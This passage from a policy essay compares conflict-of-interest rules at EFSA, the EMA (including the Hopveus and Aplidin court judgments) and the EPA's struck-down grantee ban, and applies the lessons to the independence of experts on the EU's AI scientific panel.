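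The thresholds work only if experts declare their interests honestly, so EFSA checks a random sample of declarations twice a year and can ask experts for their tax declarations. An expert who leaves out a disqualifying interest can be dismissed and banned for up to ten years. If EFSA suspends or dismisses someone, it must also find out how much that person influenced the opinions they worked on. Tax declarations would be particularly useful to an AI regulator, because private consultancies are hard to find in public records.

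### Hearing experts and waivers

If someone EFSA would not appoint has data or knowledge that a group needs, EFSA can still invite them as a hearing expert. Hearing experts fill in a declaration, which EFSA publishes but does not screen because their role is limited. They may present a topic and answer questions, but they may not join the members' discussion, draft, vote, chair the meeting or act as rapporteur. A food company's toxicologist could therefore explain how she ran a study, but could not help decide what it proved.

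Because of the ban on discussion, if members misunderstand the study after the toxicologist has finished, she cannot correct them unless they ask her another question. A group that knows little about the subject may not realise that it needs to ask.

A waiver allows an expert to do more than a hearing does, including discussing and drafting, but not chairing or being rapporteur. EFSA grants waivers only for working groups and peer reviews, and only if the expert is essential, a search has found no suitable alternative and a hearing would not be enough. Current industry employees and shareholders can never get one. American officials can grant a waiver without first trying a hearing.

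EFSA's order of preference would suit an AI regulator. A provider's engineer could explain what a monitoring log records and leave the panel to decide whether the monitoring was adequate. The panel might need a recently departed engineer's advice throughout a long investigation, so that engineer would be a better candidate for a waiver.

### The expert with a rival drug

The court case over Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, concerned two members of the EMA's expert group. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), one was the principal investigator in a European trial of AD 04, another treatment for the same condition. The other advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen on particular medicines.

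The General Court, the EU's lower court, had found no conflict of interest. The Court of Justice rejected all three of its main reasons.

| The General Court's reason | The Court of Justice's answer |
|---|---|
| The drugs were not rivals, because AD 04 was for patients who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for those who wanted to stop | A patient may move from one goal to the other, and a doctor may switch drugs accordingly |
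| The EMA's policy allowed the trial's investigator to help assess a rival drug | The EMA must apply its policy in line with the right to good administration |
| The group decided collectively, neither expert led it, and nobody had shown that they were biased | Any member can influence a confidential discussion, and the company could not know what they had said |

The last answer depends on the difference between subjective and objective impartiality. *Subjective impartiality* concerns whether an expert was in fact prejudiced. *Objective impartiality* requires an agency to offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt" about bias. The maker of AD 04 stood to gain if Hopveus failed, which was enough to raise legitimate doubt whether or not its investigator was prejudiced.

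The court accepted that the need for good scientific advice can justify relaxing this standard somewhat. But even an agency that wants as many experts as possible may not let someone working on a rival product judge an application without restrictions. Barring that person only from the final deliberations and vote is not enough, because they could still sway the earlier discussion.

By the same reasoning, an evaluator under contract to one AI provider should not help judge another provider's model. Frontier models probably compete more directly than these two drugs did, because many customers can easily switch between models. The judgment also strengthens the case for asking the European AI panel's members from Apollo Research to stay out of alerts about OpenAI's rivals as well as those about OpenAI.

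### What the annulment achieved

The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment because of the experts' ties, but it annulled the refusal of Hopveus because the EMA had not followed its own published guidelines on which experts to consult. Under those guidelines, the EMA's committee was to "systematically consult" the standing group in the relevant field if a company asked in time and gave reasons. D & A Pharma had asked for the psychiatry group, but the EMA convened a temporary group instead. This error was enough to annul the refusal, so the court did not need to decide whether the experts' ties would also have voided it. The court did say that a conflict of interest in an expert group seriously flaws the procedure, so a future applicant could probably win on that ground alone.

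An agency that publishes a strict rule can therefore be held to it. An AI provider challenging a decision could argue that the Commission had bound itself to the literal ban on contracts in its 2025 call for the AI panel, and then appointed someone the ban excluded.

Annulment cancels a decision but does not replace it with the opposite one, so D & A Pharma did not win the right to sell Hopveus. The court also said it had no power to order the EMA to convene the psychiatry group. The Commission sent the 2020 opinion back to the agency, according to EMA's *Hopveus*. In June 2025, at France's request, the EMA began reviewing the benefits and risks of sodium oxybate, the drug's active substance, in treating alcohol dependence. The review covered medicines that the EU had not authorised centrally (EMA's *Start of union reviews* (2025)).

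The company waited three years and eight months for the annulment. An AI provider that challenged a fine might wait as long, and by then the model would be obsolete. The provider would still have good reason to want its money back, but reassessing the model would be of little use. A regulator can avoid this by resolving doubts about advisers before they give advice. The EMA was too late to do this with the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, whose expert group had met three days before the judgment, according to Citeline.

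### When part of a hospital is a drug company

Nine months before the Hopveus ruling, the same court had decided how far an employer's business affects the independence of its staff, in a case about Aplidin, a cancer drug from the Spanish company Pharma Mar. Two of the experts who advised the EMA on the drug worked at a university institute linked to a hospital, which controlled a cell therapy centre that met the EMA's definition of a pharmaceutical company. The General Court had treated the whole hospital as a drug company and annulled the refusal to authorise Aplidin.

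Germany and Estonia appealed and won. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023) cites figures that show how many people the broader reading could have excluded. Estonia's only university hospital, in Tartu, had 4,656 employees, of whom four made medicines. The Charité in Berlin had 20,900, of whom at most 100 worked in its commercially oriented manufacturing units. Staff of universities and university hospitals also made up the largest part of the EMA's network of outside experts, so excluding them all could have caused a shortage of experts, especially for rare diseases.

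The court ruled that people who work for the hospital's cell therapy centre, or collaborate with it, cannot advise the EMA, but that the hospital's other staff can. It did not decide a separate complaint that one of the two experts had helped to develop rival drugs, and it sent the case back to the General Court.

This would be a sensible way to treat a university that releases a chatbot. The people who build the chatbot would count as a provider's staff, but its historians would not. However, the court was interpreting the EMA's policy, which expressly excludes research organisations from its definition of a drug company. The AI Act's definition of a provider has no general exclusion for universities, so the Commission would be wise to write the distinction between developers and other university staff into its rules.

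### How the medicines agency changed its rules

The EMA revised its policy to reflect both judgments, and the changes took effect on 1 May 2025. The *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024) now bars an expert with a current interest in a drug from all work, including discussions, on that drug and any other drug for the same condition. Members of temporary advisory groups face the same three-year cooling-off period as members of the permanent committees. If a unit of a research organisation makes medicines, that unit counts as a drug company, but the rest of the organisation does not.

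The policy also covers future jobs, which most declaration forms handle badly. A member who intends to join a company must tell the EMA immediately, even if she has signed nothing, and the EMA then removes her from all its work. The rule does not cover a member who hopes for an offer but does not yet intend to join a company.

If only a few people have the necessary expertise and all of them have conflicts, the EMA can call one as an *expert witness*. The witness attends only the part of the meeting at which the company is present. The company can also ask questions, so it has a chance to challenge a hostile witness. EFSA's rules for hearing experts do not provide for this.

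The two agencies treat several ties differently from each other and from the EU's AI panel.

| Expert's tie to a company | EFSA | EMA advisory group | EU AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works there now | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Owns shares in it | Excluded | Excluded | Officials decide, if the holding is above the threshold |
| Left its staff a year ago | Excluded | No part in work on its products | Officials decide |
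| Sold its shares last month | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Has a laboratory with a grant from it | Excluded if private money exceeds 25% of relevant funds | Usually eligible | Officials decide |

The EMA counts a past job against an expert for longer than EFSA does, but it is more lenient about grants. A company grant to an expert's institution prevents her from acting as rapporteur on that company's drugs, but not from taking part as an ordinary member. If the grant pays for developing a medicine under an agreement with the company, stricter rules apply.

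Some respondents to the EMA's consultation feared the agency would lose experts it needed. One organisation of healthcare professionals said a three-year wait for doctors who had led trials could exclude critical expertise. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, warned that strict readings of the policy could worsen "significant workforce challenges", according to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. The patients' federation EFA (2025) pointed out that patient representatives are few and could be excluded just for telling companies what patients need.

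Prescrire (2025), a French drug journal, called the idea that the best experts necessarily have company ties "fallacious" and told the EMA to build up a network of independent experts. It also wanted an independent ethics expert to check declarations of interest and report to the European Parliament every year.

The EMA's own forecast fell between these positions. In its *Outcome of Public consultation on Policy 0044* (2025), it expected little effect on its permanent committees, whose members are mostly long-standing employees of national regulators. It thought outside specialists might become harder to find, and suggested looking beyond doctors who had run trials to those who had treated patients with the disease. These doctors are good substitutes because they can learn a lot about a disease without a company's help. People who test released AI models, or defend organisations against attacks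 that use them, are a partial equivalent, but they will not have seen how a provider tests a model before release.

The EMA also rejected requests to treat strong opinions as conflicts of interest. Two drug companies and a patient group had raised concerns about experts who had publicly criticised a company or taken a side in a scientific dispute. The EMA replied that excluding people for their views would not respect freedom of speech, and that its groups include members with different perspectives. The second argument is weaker for a rapporteur, who does much of the work alone.

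### The environment agency's ban on its own grantees

In October 2017 the EPA, then led by Scott Pruitt, announced that nobody could sit on its advisory committees while receiving one of its research grants. The ban covered lead researchers, their co-investigators and anyone else who would "reap substantial direct benefits" from a grant, according to the court order that later struck it down (Cote, 2020). The agency said a grant could interfere with a member's independence, or appear to. It did not impose a similar ban on scientists with industry funding.

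Some scientists lost their seats because they held grants, and others gave up their grants to stay, according to Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020). Those who stayed lost money for the research that was often why the EPA had wanted their advice.

The EPA had some reason for concern, since a researcher who relies on an agency for money may hesitate to tell it that its methods are poor. But a company usually has a clear financial interest in weaker pollution limits, while an agency gains nothing so obvious from a particular scientific answer. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* reported critics' arguments that the ban unlawfully favoured scientists with industry ties and disqualified many of the most knowledgeable people in their fields.

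A rule can have this effect without adding anyone from industry. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 scientists are qualified for a committee and the agency chooses at random from those eligible. Of the 100, 40 have grants from the agency, 20 have industry ties and 40 have neither.

| Rule | Eligible scientists | Share with industry ties | Share with agency grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | 100 | 20% | 40% |
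| Exclude agency grantees | 60 | 33% | 0% |
| Exclude people with industry ties | 80 | 0% | 50% |
| Exclude both | 40 | 0% | 0% |

Excluding the agency's grantees raises industry's expected share of a 15-member committee from three seats to five. Excluding only people with industry ties raises the grantees' share instead. EFSA's rules have some of this effect, since they restrict industry money but never count EFSA's own assignments as a conflict. Excluding both groups avoids favouring either one, but it removes 60% of the candidates.

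### How the ban ended

Scientists and non-profits challenged the directive in three federal courts. In February 2020 Judge Denise Cote, in New York, ruled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. According to DTN's *EPA Science Board Directive Defeated* (2020), she found that the EPA had not properly explained its change of policy, and had not addressed the effect on the committees' balance or considered the scientists who had relied on the old rules. In April she struck down the ban on grantees and told the agency to return to its earlier standards.

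Two appeals courts also ruled against the EPA. One held that the law requires agency heads to at least consider how new membership limits might affect a committee, according to The Hill's *Court says EPA erred in blocking agency grantees from serving*. The other, in Washington, revived a dismissed case, holding that federal regulations on advisory committees gave judges a standard to apply (Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, 2020). That makes committee rules easier to challenge than they seemed after the 1989 food safety case.

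In June 2020 the EPA (2020) announced that it would not appeal the New York decision. The immediate effect was probably small, because the agency's head still had broad discretion over whom to appoint. Cote's ruling left open whether a grant can ever be a conflict of interest. An agency that gave better reasons, and showed it had considered balance, might be able to introduce a similar ban.

An AI regulator could repeat the EPA's mistake without intending to favour industry. If the EU's AI Office excluded everyone whose employer it pays, the panel's two members from METR would have to leave, while a professor with a large grant from Google could stay. Judging both sources of money by the same test would be fairer. A researcher funded by the AI Office could then help assess a provider's model, but should stay out of decisions about the programme that funds her.
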